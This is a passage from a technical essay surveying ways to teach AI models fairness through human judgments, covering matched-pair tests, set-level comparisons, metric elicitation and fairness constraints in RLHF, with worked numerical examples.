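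The students' standards differed widely. For some, a small loss of accuracy removed most of the inconsistency, while for others the trade-off was no better than mixing the most accurate predictor with random guesses. The number of pairs a student chose explained only part of this variation. Among students who chose about 16 pairs, the predictors' error rates differed by nearly 8 percentage points, compared with a range of 32% to 50% across all students. When the researchers pooled everyone's answers, about a quarter of the constraints accounted for all the lost accuracy.

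In this experiment, predictors that followed the students' judgments more closely also tended to have a smaller difference in false positive rates between Black and white defendants. The correlation was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups. Jung and colleagues caution that the results shouldn't guide policy on COMPAS, because the students were not people it affected.

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried to recover distances from judgments about one person at a time. Twenty Americans who had served on juries rated, on a five-point scale, how likely each of 200 defendants was to reoffend. The researchers treated defendants with similar ratings as similar. They used 140 defendants to learn which facts the distance should depend on and tested the result on the other 60, repeating this ten times with different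 random splits.

The learned distances predicted a new defendant's rating from the ratings of similar people only slightly better than a simple distance between the defendants' data did. They were clearly better at identifying which of two defendants was more like a third. This shows that ratings contain some usable information about similarity, but the recovered distance may still be unfair. If a juror rates Black defendants as riskier than white defendants with the same record, the method will learn to treat those defendants as different.

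Similar ratings also didn't lead the jurors to similar decisions, so knowing that two people pose the same risk doesn't settle how to treat them. Among the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, one juror would have granted bail to 76.5% and another to none.

Shah separated the question of who is similar from the question of how much their scores may differ. For each of two populations, African-American and Caucasian defendants, ten people judged the similarity of 500 pairs. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Then 30 Black and 30 white respondents each saw 200 pairs of similar defendants with their risk scores, and said whether the difference in scores was acceptable. The typical Black respondent was as likely to accept as to reject a difference of about 4 points out of 100, and the typical white respondent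 a difference of about 6. By either standard, a 12-point difference between similar people would be too large. A second way of summarising the answers left open whether the two panels really differed. Each panel judged only defendants of its own race, so the answers don't limit how far scores may differ between the races.

A system can also satisfy such a limit without changing any decisions. Shah took a predictor that violated the limits in 22% of comparisons and moved every score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5. The observed violations disappeared, but every score stayed on the same side of 0.5, so a court using 0.5 as its cut-off would have made the same decisions. Raters who compare scores may therefore approve a system whose decisions they would reject.

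### Changing only the name

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by making two cases identical except for one trait. The distance between them should then be zero by construction, so nobody has to weigh an arm against a finger or experience against exam results. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to learn distances. The first method takes a group of examples that deserve the same treatment, such as people's names, finds the directions in which a model's internal descriptions of them vary, and ignores those directions when measuring distance. The second method learns from people's yes-or-no judgments of whether two examples are comparable. It assumes that the chance of a yes at distance d is 2σ(−d), which is 100% at distance 0, about 54% at distance 1 and 24% at distance 2. The paper recommends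 the first method when people can supply consistent groups, and the second when judgments are noisy.

Social scientists used matched pairs long before chatbots existed. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applied the method to ChatGPT users. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took the first messages from real chats, had six models answer each message as if the user had different names, and compared the answers. The study used 1.1 million messages and covered 66 common tasks, such as writing a story.

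One user had asked for project ideas for "ECE", an abbreviation that can refer to a field of education or of engineering. If a model suggests education projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man, it may be following a stereotype, but chatbots answer partly at random, so a single difference could be luck. Eloundou and colleagues therefore measured

net rate = P(difference fits a harmful stereotype) − P(difference fits its reverse)

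If both sexes got each kind of answer half the time, a quarter of the pairs would fit the stereotype and a quarter would fit its reverse, so the net rate would be zero.

Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. When the researchers told it which answer had gone to which group, it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They reduced this problem by hiding the groups and asking it to work out which assignment would be stereotypical. Its ratings of gender stereotypes then correlated closely with people's, at 0.86. The correlations for racial stereotypes were lower: 0.75 for Asian, 0.67 for Black and 0.34 for Hispanic names, each compared with white names.

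In ordinary chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% of answer pairs for every model. It was highest in open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. The study found no significant difference in the quality of answers to men and women or to people of different races.

The researchers also tested models before and after reinforcement learning, and found roughly 3 to 12 times less bias in the final versions. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary training can reduce unequal treatment without anyone comparing two users. One likely reason is that training makes models better at giving everyone the same correct answer. When asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini gave Melissa an answer about adults and infants and Anthony one about chromosomes, while the final version gave both the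 answer 11. That explanation would not apply to open files, which have no single correct answer.

Anthropic used matched prompts to test political even-handedness in *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025). Each of the 1,350 pairs contained two requests for the same kind of help, written from opposite political viewpoints, and a Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and engaged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Because the two answers should differ in content, the judge had to compare their quality rather than check whether they were the same.

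### Turning the test into a reward

Jung, Lahoti and Mukherjee, each with colleagues, used judgments about pairs to train predictors. The tests of language models have mainly been used for measurement. Eloundou and colleagues present theirs as a way to monitor bias and guide efforts to reduce it. Anthropic described training Claude to be even-handed by rewarding single responses with desirable traits, such as balanced information on political questions, which differs from rewarding how a pair is treated.

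A reward for pairs of letters, unlike a reward for single letters, can favour consistency without encouraging or discouraging recommendations. Suppose a model writes one letter about each applicant in a matched pair, and earns 1 if it recommends both or neither and 0 if it recommends only one.

But this reward would not teach the model to give people equal chances. If the model recommends the applicant with a group A name with probability p and the one with a group B name with probability q, the two letters agree with probability

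pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With recommendation rates of 60% and 48%, the two letters agree 49.6% of the time. With a fair rate of 54% for both, they agree 50.3% of the time, which is hardly better. The model would get a much higher reward by recommending everyone or nobody, since the letters would then always agree. That might be acceptable if every applicant deserved a recommendation, but it would be useless to an employer who can accept only 540.

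The unfairness is visible in which applicant the disagreements favour. At recommendation rates of 60% and 48%, the model recommends only the group A applicant in 31.2% of pairs and only the group B applicant in 19.2%. The difference is the 12-point gap, which the net rate of Eloundou and colleagues would also measure. No single pair reveals the unfairness, because a fair lottery also produces disagreements in both directions. A rater who sees one pair can recognise a bad reason or an obvious double standard, but detecting unequal chances takes many pairs or repeated letters about the same two people.

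### Traits that can't be swapped cleanly

Changing a name can change more than one implied trait. Eloundou and colleagues note that language models associate first names with age and religion as well as with race and sex, and do so more strongly for some names than others. A difference between the answers given for two names might reflect any of these associations.

Other facts in a file may no longer fit after the swap. Morehouse is a men's college, so giving a graduate's file a woman's name creates an unlikely applicant, and the model may react to the contradiction. Deleting the college too would remove a real qualification. Matched prompts about politics have a similar problem, since the evidence for opposing claims may not be equally strong. If the model hedges more in one answer, a judge has to decide whether it was biased or accurate.

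Swapping names also misses any bias that depends on how people write or what they ask about, because the test keeps the message the same. The test can replay only the first message of a chat, since a different answer might have led the user to reply differently.

### When people should be treated differently

Some differences in treatment are correct. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of an American shop that bans headwear. It may have to make an exception for an employee's hijab, but not for a baseball cap. A model that gave the same advice about both would be consistent but wrong. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that a model that ignored group differences could get a perfect score on 32 of them.

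Their own suite has eight parts, each with 1,000 questions on which the right answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 on which it doesn't. Four parts concern facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four depend on values, such as whether a harmful stereotype makes the same insult worse for one group than another. Two scores summarise the results:

- *Difference awareness* is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the right group.
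- *Contextual awareness* is the number of those correct answers divided by itself plus the number of times the model wrongly distinguishes between groups in the second 1,000.

A model that gets 700 of the first set right and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 300 of the second set scores 0.7 on both measures. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on the first measure.

Among ten models tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on popular fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias nearly always lowered difference awareness in the three larger models the researchers examined. For example, when told to be fair, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that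 neither sex was.

Training on a question such as "Did the model treat these two people the same?" could have the same effect as those instructions. Raters would instead need to ask whether the model treated the two people as it should have, and their answers would depend on their knowledge and values. They could look up the law on headwear, but they might never agree on whether to make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, which is another question in the suite. Wang, Phan and colleagues let users choose which parts of the suite fit their values, and they intend the suite for evaluation, not training.

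Lahoti and colleagues describe a similar disagreement about university admissions. Students can pay to retake the SAT, an American admissions test, and report only their best score. One expert might therefore judge a Black student with a slightly lower score to be as deserving as a white student with a higher one, while another might insist on comparing the scores directly. The first expert places the two groups closer together than the second does, so under the Lipschitz condition the experts also disagree about how large a gap in admissions the university may have between them.

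## Asking people to compare sets of outputs or whole policies

Raters can spot a double standard in a pair of letters but not a gap between groups, so developers could ask them to judge a collection of outputs together. In such a set-level judgment, raters might decide which of two folders of 50 letters treats the applicants more fairly. They could also compare two whole policies, using a summary of how each affects everyone.

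Robertson and colleagues interviewed parents and community members about how school districts assign pupils to schools. They call the form in which people state their wishes a "preference language", and argue that its design determines how people can take part in a decision. RLHF usually asks raters to judge individual outputs, which gives them no way to object to a pattern across outputs.

### Judging nine pictures at once

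Sets of pictures are easy to judge because several pictures fit on one screen. In *Generalized People Diversity*, Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024) developed a way to choose which pictures an image search shows first, so that the people in them vary more. To test it, they showed annotators the nine pictures it chose beside the nine most relevant ones, and asked which set showed people from a wider range of social and cultural backgrounds, or whether the two were equally diverse. The eight annotators included two each from Brazil, Ghana, India and the Philippines, and one from each country judged each comparison.

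The table gives the percentage of judgments that called the new set more diverse, minus the percentage that called it less diverse:

| What the choice of pictures took into account | Searches for occupations | Searches for people |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of difference between people (the new method) | +57.9 | +53.9 |
| Skin tone and gender expression only | +31.2 | +42.1 |
| Any visual difference | −30.5 | +55.6 |
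| Chance | +4.2 | +23.8 |

Many of the pictures for occupations were drawings or scenes in which people were hardly visible, so choosing pictures only because they looked different made the people shown less varied. The pictures for people were mostly close-ups, and the researchers had added about ten to each 100 to widen the range, which probably explains why even random selection did well there. All of these judgments required seeing more than one picture.

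The method itself, however, learned from smaller judgments: annotators looked at 30,000 groups of three pictures and picked the person who differed most from the other two. Without an earlier step that used text descriptions, training on these choices improved diversity by only 8 and 12 points. One of the explanations Srinivasan and colleagues suggest is that picking the odd one out differs from judging a set. They also suggest that learning directly from set-level judgments may help.

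The annotators' choices in the groups of three also showed what they meant by diversity. In 100 of the groups, one picture differed from the others in skin tone and another in gender expression. The annotators picked the picture with the different gender expression 81 times and the one with the different skin tone 11 times. In 12 other groups, one person wore a hijab and two wore Western clothes, and the annotators consistently picked the person in the hijab. A model trained to match these choices could vary gender expression and dress while showing people of nearly the same skin tone.

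### How much a batch reveals

Outputs vary by chance, so a few stories from a balanced model can look lopsided. Suppose a model writes n independent stories about doctors, each with probability p of being about a man, and the developer wants half the doctors to be men. Let m be the share of men in the batch. Its average is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/n, so the expected squared distance from one half is

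E[(m − 0.5)²] = p(1 − p)/n + (p − 0.5)²

Because p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)², this equals

0.25/n + (1 − 1/n)(p − 0.5)²

With one story, the second term vanishes and the result is 0.25 for every p, because the story is about either a man or a woman and both are equally far from parity. Scoring single stories by their distance from parity therefore gives no information about whether the model is balanced.

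| Stories in the batch | p = 50% | p = 60% | p = 80% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.170 | 0.250 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.092 | 0.250 |

Sets of two stories give half the difference in expected score that sets of unlimited size would give, and sets of 16 give 94% of it. But these are averages over many sets, and a single comparison can favor the wrong model. Suppose a rater sees six stories from a balanced model and six from one that writes about men 80% of the time, and prefers the set closer to an even split between men and women. The rater will choose the balanced model's set 64% of the time, choose the other set 13% of the time, and find them equally balanced 23% of the time. If the second model writes about men 60% of the time, those figures become 36%, 30% and 34%.

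A batch that measures a gap between groups needs letters about both. With n letters about each group, and recommendation rates p and q, the expected squared gap in the batch is

(p − q)² + [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/n

When n = 1, this is the probability that the two letters disagree, which is nearly the same for fair and unfair rates, as with matched pairs. With 500 letters per group, it is 0.0154 for rates of 60% and 48%, 0.0010 for a fair policy with both rates at 54%, and zero for a model that recommends everyone. Recommending everyone now earns almost no extra reward, and the unfair policy scores far worse than the fair one.

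Reliably detecting the 12-point gap requires 267 letters per group, which is more than people can easily read. At a minute per letter, reading them all would take almost nine hours for one policy.

### Comparing policies by their results

People can compare policies using a summary of their results, without reading individual outputs. In metric elicitation, a person compares pairs of decision rules this way, and an algorithm infers what the person values from many such comparisons. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, 2020) extends the method to fairness between groups. The person sees only how often each rule makes each kind of mistake in each group. For the letters, the person would see how often deserving members of each group miss a recommendation and how often undeserving members get one.

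The method assumes that people prefer the policy with the lower cost, where

cost = (1 − λ) Σ aᵢrᵢ + λ Σ bᵢ|rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B)|

Here rᵢ is the overall rate of mistake i, and rᵢ(A) and rᵢ(B) are its rates in the two groups. The weight aᵢ is how bad the mistake is, and bᵢ is how bad it is for the groups to differ in their rates of it. The trade-off λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of equality relative to accuracy. The absolute value penalizes a gap in either direction, which no reward for single outputs can do.

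Suppose everyone merits a recommendation, so there is only one kind of mistake, and both its weights are 1. A policy that passes over 40% of group A and 52% of group B has a loss of 0.46(1 − λ) + 0.12λ. One that passes over 48% of both groups has a loss of 0.48(1 − λ). Anyone who prefers the equal policy must have a λ above 1/7, or about 0.14. If the same person would rather keep the unequal policy than pass over 54% of both groups, λ must also be below 0.4, so the two answers together place it between 1/7 and 0.4.

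The full algorithm finds the weights one at a time. To learn a, it presents policies that make each type of mistake equally often in every group, so the policies don't differ in equality between groups. To learn b, it varies the results for one group while everyone in the other gets the same decision. It then searches for λ.

The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights. If each round of four questions halves the remaining range, the formula from Hiranandani and colleagues gives about 550 questions for two possible decisions and two groups, at the precision they used in their experiments. With five groups it gives about 3,600, because there are ten pairs of groups to compare.

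The researchers generated weights at random and had a program, rather than a person, answer the questions using those weights. The algorithm recovered the weights closely. It should work equally well for someone who has such a cost in mind and makes mistakes only when two policies are almost equally good, but the experiment doesn't show that people meet these conditions.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried a simpler version with ten people. The participants compared systems for diagnosing breast cancer, using charts of what would happen to 100 patients. The comparisons involved no groups or fairness term, so the algorithm had only one weight to find. It then predicted between 73% and 100% of each participant's next 15 choices, and 91% on average.

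All ten participants thought a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. Their choices implied figures from about 1.8 to about 31 times as bad, although the search was too coarse to measure the highest precisely. Being able to infer such figures from choices is a real advantage of comparing policies, since people may find it just as hard to say how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller gap between groups. But Ali and colleagues did not test another method, so it is hard to judge how good 91% is. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020), a follow-up to the method of Hiranandani and colleagues, describes a preliminary ten-person study that also recovered a simple weighting of mistakes.

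A summary of rates also can't distinguish a policy that treats similar people alike from one that favours the official's friends if both have the same rates. Nobody can count mistakes without knowing who merited a recommendation, and open files have no right answer. For those files, people would have to compare recommendation rates instead.

### Training on a shared score

Set reinforcement learning uses judgments about sets to train a model that writes one output at a time. The model writes several outputs, the whole set receives one score, and training makes the outputs in high-scoring sets more likely. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) requires a score that no fixed reward for single outputs could replace. One can always credit an output with the average score of the sets it might belong to, but that average is not a fixed reward, because it depends on what else the policy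 writes and so changes as the policy changes.

To save computation, they form many small sets from one larger sample. Each output's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets. Suppose a model writes four stories, three about male doctors and one about a female doctor, and a pair of stories scores 1 if it includes one of each and 0 otherwise. Three of the six possible pairs score 1, so the overall average is 0.5. Every pair with the female doctor's story scores 1, so that story's credit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Each story about a male doctor is in three pairs, only one of which scores 1, so its credit is 1/3 − 0.5 ≈ −0.17. Training then makes stories about female doctors more likely. If two of the four stories were about female doctors, every story would get zero credit.

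Orney and colleagues used the method to make models try more varied approaches to reasoning problems. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) used it to reward sets of attempts that the model could combine into a good final answer. In both cases, all the outputs in a set answer the same prompt. A set for judging the letters would have to cover prompts about different applicants, but the same calculation could assign the credit.

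Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, applied a shared score to the people in generated images. They had the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 draw 16 images for each prompt, and a classifier sorted the people into four skin tones. Each batch received the score

−√[Σ (share of the batch with each skin tone − 0.25)²]

which is highest when there are four images of each tone. On portraits of 100 occupations, training reduced the distance from equal shares from 0.556 to 0.453. If the three less common tones had equal shares, that would mean a fall from about 73% to 64% in the share of the most common one. The training clearly helped, but left the images far from equal.

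In the same experiments, training without a set-level score, on the reward model ImageReward alone, increased the distance from 0.567 to 0.659 across several test sets. Training only on skin tone reduced the distance to 0.479 but lowered the average ImageReward score from 0.273 to 0.093. Training on both, together with a reward for drawing the requested objects, gave a distance of 0.499 and an ImageReward score of 0.701, not far below the 0.783 from training on ImageReward alone.

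Zhang and colleagues also asked raters to compare two sets of six portraits and choose the one with the more diverse skin tones. They told the raters that a good set has a balance of light and dark skin, so the raters were checking whether the images met the researchers' aim and had no say in what that aim was.

### Sharing credit, and leaving out small groups

A shared score doesn't distinguish the outputs that improved a set from those that didn't. If 12 of 16 images show the same skin tone, all 16 get the same low score, including the four that made the batch more varied. Training can learn which images added variety only by comparing many batches.

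Giving every output in a set the same score provides no training signal under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method. GRPO samples several outputs for a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each output's reward. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Sample What You Say* that the result is zero for every output if all the rewards are the same. They tried splitting 256 outputs into four groups and comparing the groups' scores, but training still didn't reduce the error.

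Their solution gives each output its own reward:

2 × (target share of its outcome − share of that outcome among the other outputs)

If 12 of 16 stories are about men and the target is half, each story about a man gets a reward of 2(0.5 − 11/15) ≈ −0.47, and each story about a woman gets 2(0.5 − 3/15) = 0.60. The reward still depends on the whole batch, but it now distinguishes overrepresented outputs from underrepresented ones. In one test, a small language model had to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. Training reduced its probability of answering "heads" from 68% to 4%. However, the method needs a target share, which somebody has to choose.

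Scoring whole batches can also harm small groups. Suppose a group should make up 1% of the people in a generator's images. In a batch of 16, even one member of the group is 6.25%. A model that never draws them misses the target by 1 percentage point in every batch, while a model that draws them at exactly the right rate misses it by about 1.7 points on average, so the model that leaves them out scores better. Arabi and colleagues show that this can happen whenever a target share is too small for the size of the batch. Comparing each output only with the others removes most of this bias.

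### Food donations

People can also judge one case at a time and then review the combined results of their judgments. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit that matches donated food with groups that can use it. Someone has to choose a recipient for each donation, and the most convenient one may not be the neediest.

In *WeBuildAI*, three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers compared possible recipients for individual food donations. The researchers used each person's answers to build a model of that person's priorities, and the models could then vote on where each new donation should go. The researchers also examined how the food would be distributed across many donations. The paper reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that taking part improved procedural fairness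 and the distribution of food.

The last step matters because choices that are sensible individually can add up to a lopsided distribution. Suppose two food banks are equally needy and every participant slightly prefers the nearer one. The models will then choose it every time, and the other will get nothing, though no participant wanted that. Participants who saw the totals could change their priorities or ask for the models to account for how recently each food bank received a donation. RLHF raters can rarely revise their choices after seeing what the trained model does.

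### Judging a rule by its effects on everyone

A written rule is a policy short enough for people to read. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models advises Claude to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send the same message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefits are large.

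This advice treats an answer as a policy, but training on it doesn't require scoring a set of answers. If an answer would help 990 of 1,000 senders and allow ten to do harm, its overall value is an average over all 1,000. A rater who considers all of them can judge the one answer by that average, but the size of a gap between groups is not an average of this kind.

Fairness to the job applicants also involves 1,000 different messages. A rule that letters should mention any career break sounds neutral, and every letter that follows it may be accurate. But suppose 10% of group A and 30% of group B have had a career break, and that mentioning it leads the model to advise against 60% of those people while it recommends everyone else. The model will then recommend 94% of group A and 82% of group B. A rater could foresee this 12-point gap only by knowing who has had career breaks and how the model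 responds to them. The rater also can't tell from reading the rule whether the model follows it.

### Choosing the groups

Anyone who judges a set has to decide which groups to count, and the decision can change the target. Zhang and colleagues set the same target for each of four skin tones, regardless of how common each was in the population or the profession. If their classifier had divided the darkest category in two, the same rule would have raised the target for those people from 25% to 40%. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that the groups are known in advance and don't overlap, so a policy might satisfy their measure for each sex and each race while treating women of one race badly.

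The comparison also depends on which population the outputs should reflect. A developer who wants stories about doctors to reflect reality could use the share of women among doctors worldwide, doctors in the user's country or today's medical students. Raters who see only two sets of stories may each have a different population in mind.

People comparing sets may also reward variety when the question is about fairness. People who choose several candidates at once tend to pick a more mixed group, whether men or women are in the minority. But a mixed set of recommendations can still pass over the most deserving members of every group. Variety can even produce results that don't fit the request. When Srinivasan and colleagues varied pictures only by skin tone and gender expression, a search for "bride" returned more pictures that included men.

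Scores that reward diversity have a similar weakness. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scores can rank a worse but more varied policy above a better one. For example, if a set's score is its average quality multiplied by its diversity, a set with quality 0.6 and diversity 1 scores 0.6, while a set with quality 0.9 and diversity 0.5 scores 0.45.

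They propose scoring a set by its best output under each of several possible rewards. Suppose half of all readers want a story about a male doctor and half want one about a female doctor. A set of two stories satisfies the most readers, on average, if the model writes about each sex half the time. Adding variety that nobody wants does not raise the score. But if 80% of readers wanted a male doctor, the best policy for sets of two would write about men 80% of the time, as would a policy that matches the raters' shares.

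## Adding a stated fairness constraint to a learned reward

Developers could state a fairness requirement for the trained policy, such as a limit on the group gap, instead of relying on raters to teach fairness. Raters would still compare single letters, so the reward model would learn what makes a letter good. They would no longer have to notice a pattern they can't see, but someone would have to choose the requirement and turn a fact about 1,000 letters into a training signal for each letter.

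### Turning the constraint into a bonus

Let w(y) be 1 if letter y recommends the applicant and 0 if it doesn't, and let s_A and s_B be the two groups' shares of all prompts. The expected group gap is then the average over all letters of

c(x, y) = w(y)/s_A for applicants in group A, and −w(y)/s_B for applicants in group B

With groups of equal size, each recommendation counts as 2 for group A and −2 for group B. Training should maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) while keeping the average of c at zero. The standard method for such problems, due to Lagrange, replaces the constraint with a price μ on violating it:

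E[r(x, y) − μ · c(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The new term adds μ/s_B to the reward for each recommendation in group B and subtracts μ/s_A for each one in group A. For a given μ, this is ordinary RLHF with an adjusted reward, so the best policy is π₀ exp((r − μc)/β)/Z.

Suppose all the files are open, the reward model has no preference between the two kinds of letter, and the reference model recommends 60% of group A and 48% of group B. With β = 0.1, adding about 0.024 to the reward for recommending someone in group B and subtracting the same amount for group A brings both rates to 54%. Doubling both adjustments reverses the gap, with 48% of group A and 60% of group B recommended.

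A constraint can also cancel a bias that the reward model learned from raters. In the example where raters' choices of 55% for group A and 45% for group B led to recommendation rates of 88% and 12%, a bonus and penalty of 0.20 would keep both rates at the reference model's 50%.

The developer still has to find the right penalty weight. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, do this for a limit on harmful answers. They prove that raising the weight never increases the average harm under the best policy, so a computer can search for the right weight by repeatedly halving the range. They then leave the language model unchanged, have it write several answers and pick the one with the highest adjusted score. A limit on the size of a gap needs two weights, one for each direction, and *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*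 (2025) uses two to limit the difference between groups' average rewards.

This is consistent with the proof that no reward for single outputs can express a preference for a small gap. Once the size of the adjustment is fixed, the adjusted reward is an ordinary reward for single letters. The search supplies the information about the group by measuring the gap over many letters and changing the adjustment in response.

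### Why the right bonus depends on the pool

A small example without a KL penalty shows how much the loss from a fairness constraint depends on who applies. Suppose a model recommends anyone whose merit is at least 0.5, and the developer adds 0.06 to the merit of everyone in group B.

| Applicants | Merits | Recommended without the bonus | Recommended with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.45, 0.3 | 3 | 3 (gets no bonus) |
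| Group B, first pool | 0.8, 0.6, 0.45, 0.4, 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Group B, second pool | 0.8, 0.6, 0.55, 0.46, 0.2 | 3 | 4 |

In the first pool, the bonus raises the third applicant from 0.45 to 0.51 and equalises the groups. In the second pool, the groups are already equal, so the same bonus creates a gap in favour of group B. So whether a group B applicant with a merit of 0.46 should get a recommendation depends on who else applied. The right bonus is not a fixed property of the output, because nobody could work it out from that applicant's file and letter alone.

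Chittepu and colleagues face the same difficulty. They set their penalty using a sample of prompts, and warn that it may be wrong if later prompts differ. A developer could keep measuring the gap and adjusting the penalty, but would need to know which letters belong to the same pool.

*Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) shows that the most accurate yes-or-no rule under a parity constraint moves each group's threshold away from one half by an amount inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. If group B were a fifth of the applicants, its threshold would move four times as far as group A's. According to *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), when the rule has no direct information about a person's group, the correction depends on how likely the person is to belong to it. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*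 (2025) finds the same kind of correction for each person when a constraint covers several traits.

The first pool also shows how the constraint can conflict with individual fairness. Both groups contain an applicant with a merit of 0.45, but the model recommends only the one in group B. If the scores are accurate, the model is treating equally deserving people differently. If raters' prejudice has lowered group B's scores by 0.05, the bonus corrects for that prejudice. The constraint produces the same bonus in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence to tell which is true.

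### FARO

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, apply a constraint one stage earlier, while training the reward model. Their method, FARO, minimises the usual loss on raters' comparisons plus a penalty:

loss + Σ λᵢ(|q₁ − qᵢ| − γᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the average probability that the reward model gives to the choices raters actually made in group i, γᵢ is the permitted difference from a reference group, and λᵢ is the penalty for exceeding it. The algorithm starts with every penalty at zero, trains a reward model, raises the penalties for any violated constraints and trains again. At the end it averages the models from all the rounds. Comparing every group with one reference group means that nine groups need 8 comparisons instead of 36, and any two groups within 0.02 of the reference are within 0.04 of each other.

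Choi and colleagues prove that the result will nearly satisfy the constraints, given enough rounds and data. But the proof assumes a convex problem, in which averaging solutions can't increase the violation. Neural networks don't have this property, so a developer would still have to measure the differences.

The researchers trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of comparisons that includes demographic details about the people who made them. They tested the results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. BBQ's ambiguous questions leave out the facts needed to answer them, so the correct response is that one can't tell. These are the bias scores on those questions, where zero means no bias:

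| Model | Original | Parity constraint | Equalized odds constraint | Conditional constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

The conditional constraint, which the paper calls counterfactual fairness, compares groups only among people who share a trait that a model may properly use, such as age in an educational setting. Bias fell in all nine tests, and accuracy changed little in most of them. In a second experiment, the reward model picked one of ten responses to prompts about various groups. For Gemma, the toxicity of the chosen responses relative to ordinary ones fell from a baseline of 0.71 to between 0.19 and 0.46, depending on the constraint. The other two models improved only slightly.

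These results don't show how much the constraint contributed. The BBQ table compares FARO with the original language models, but not with a reward model trained on PRISM without a constraint, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM. The differences between the three constraints suggest that the choice of constraint matters, but they don't show how an unconstrained model would have done. The BBQ test also used the reward model to choose between answers, so it doesn't show what a policy trained on that reward would write.

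Gemma's baseline also has a problem. Choi and colleagues say they used published scores, and they list an accuracy of 83.20% on unambiguous questions and 63.91% on ambiguous ones. But *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the model, gives 69.31% for unambiguous questions and 83.20% for ambiguous ones. The accuracy comparison for Gemma is therefore unreliable.

BBQ scores can also change with the wording of the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested the larger Gemma 2 9B with 22 combinations of prompts. On a scale from −1 to 1, its bias score for ambiguous questions about age ranged from 0.106 to 0.278. If FARO's scores are percentages on the same scale, the improvement for Gemma was 0.079, less than half that range. But in the other eight categories, the scores varied by 0.04 or less, so wording alone probably does not explain the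 whole improvement.

### What FARO equalises

FARO's parity constraint requires the reward model to predict raters' choices equally well for each group. It has the same name as demographic parity but measures something else. The constraint is useful because a reward model that predicts men's preferences better than women's will probably serve women worse. In PRISM, the groups consist of raters, so the constraint is closer to fairness towards raters than towards the people a letter describes.

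Applying the constraint to groups of applicants wouldn't close the gap in their recommendation rates. When the raters choose the recommendation 55% of the time for group A and 45% for group B, a reward model that fits their choices gives those choices an average probability of 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 in both groups. This satisfies FARO's constraint, so its penalty weights stay at zero and the trained policy still recommends 88% of group A and 12% of group B.

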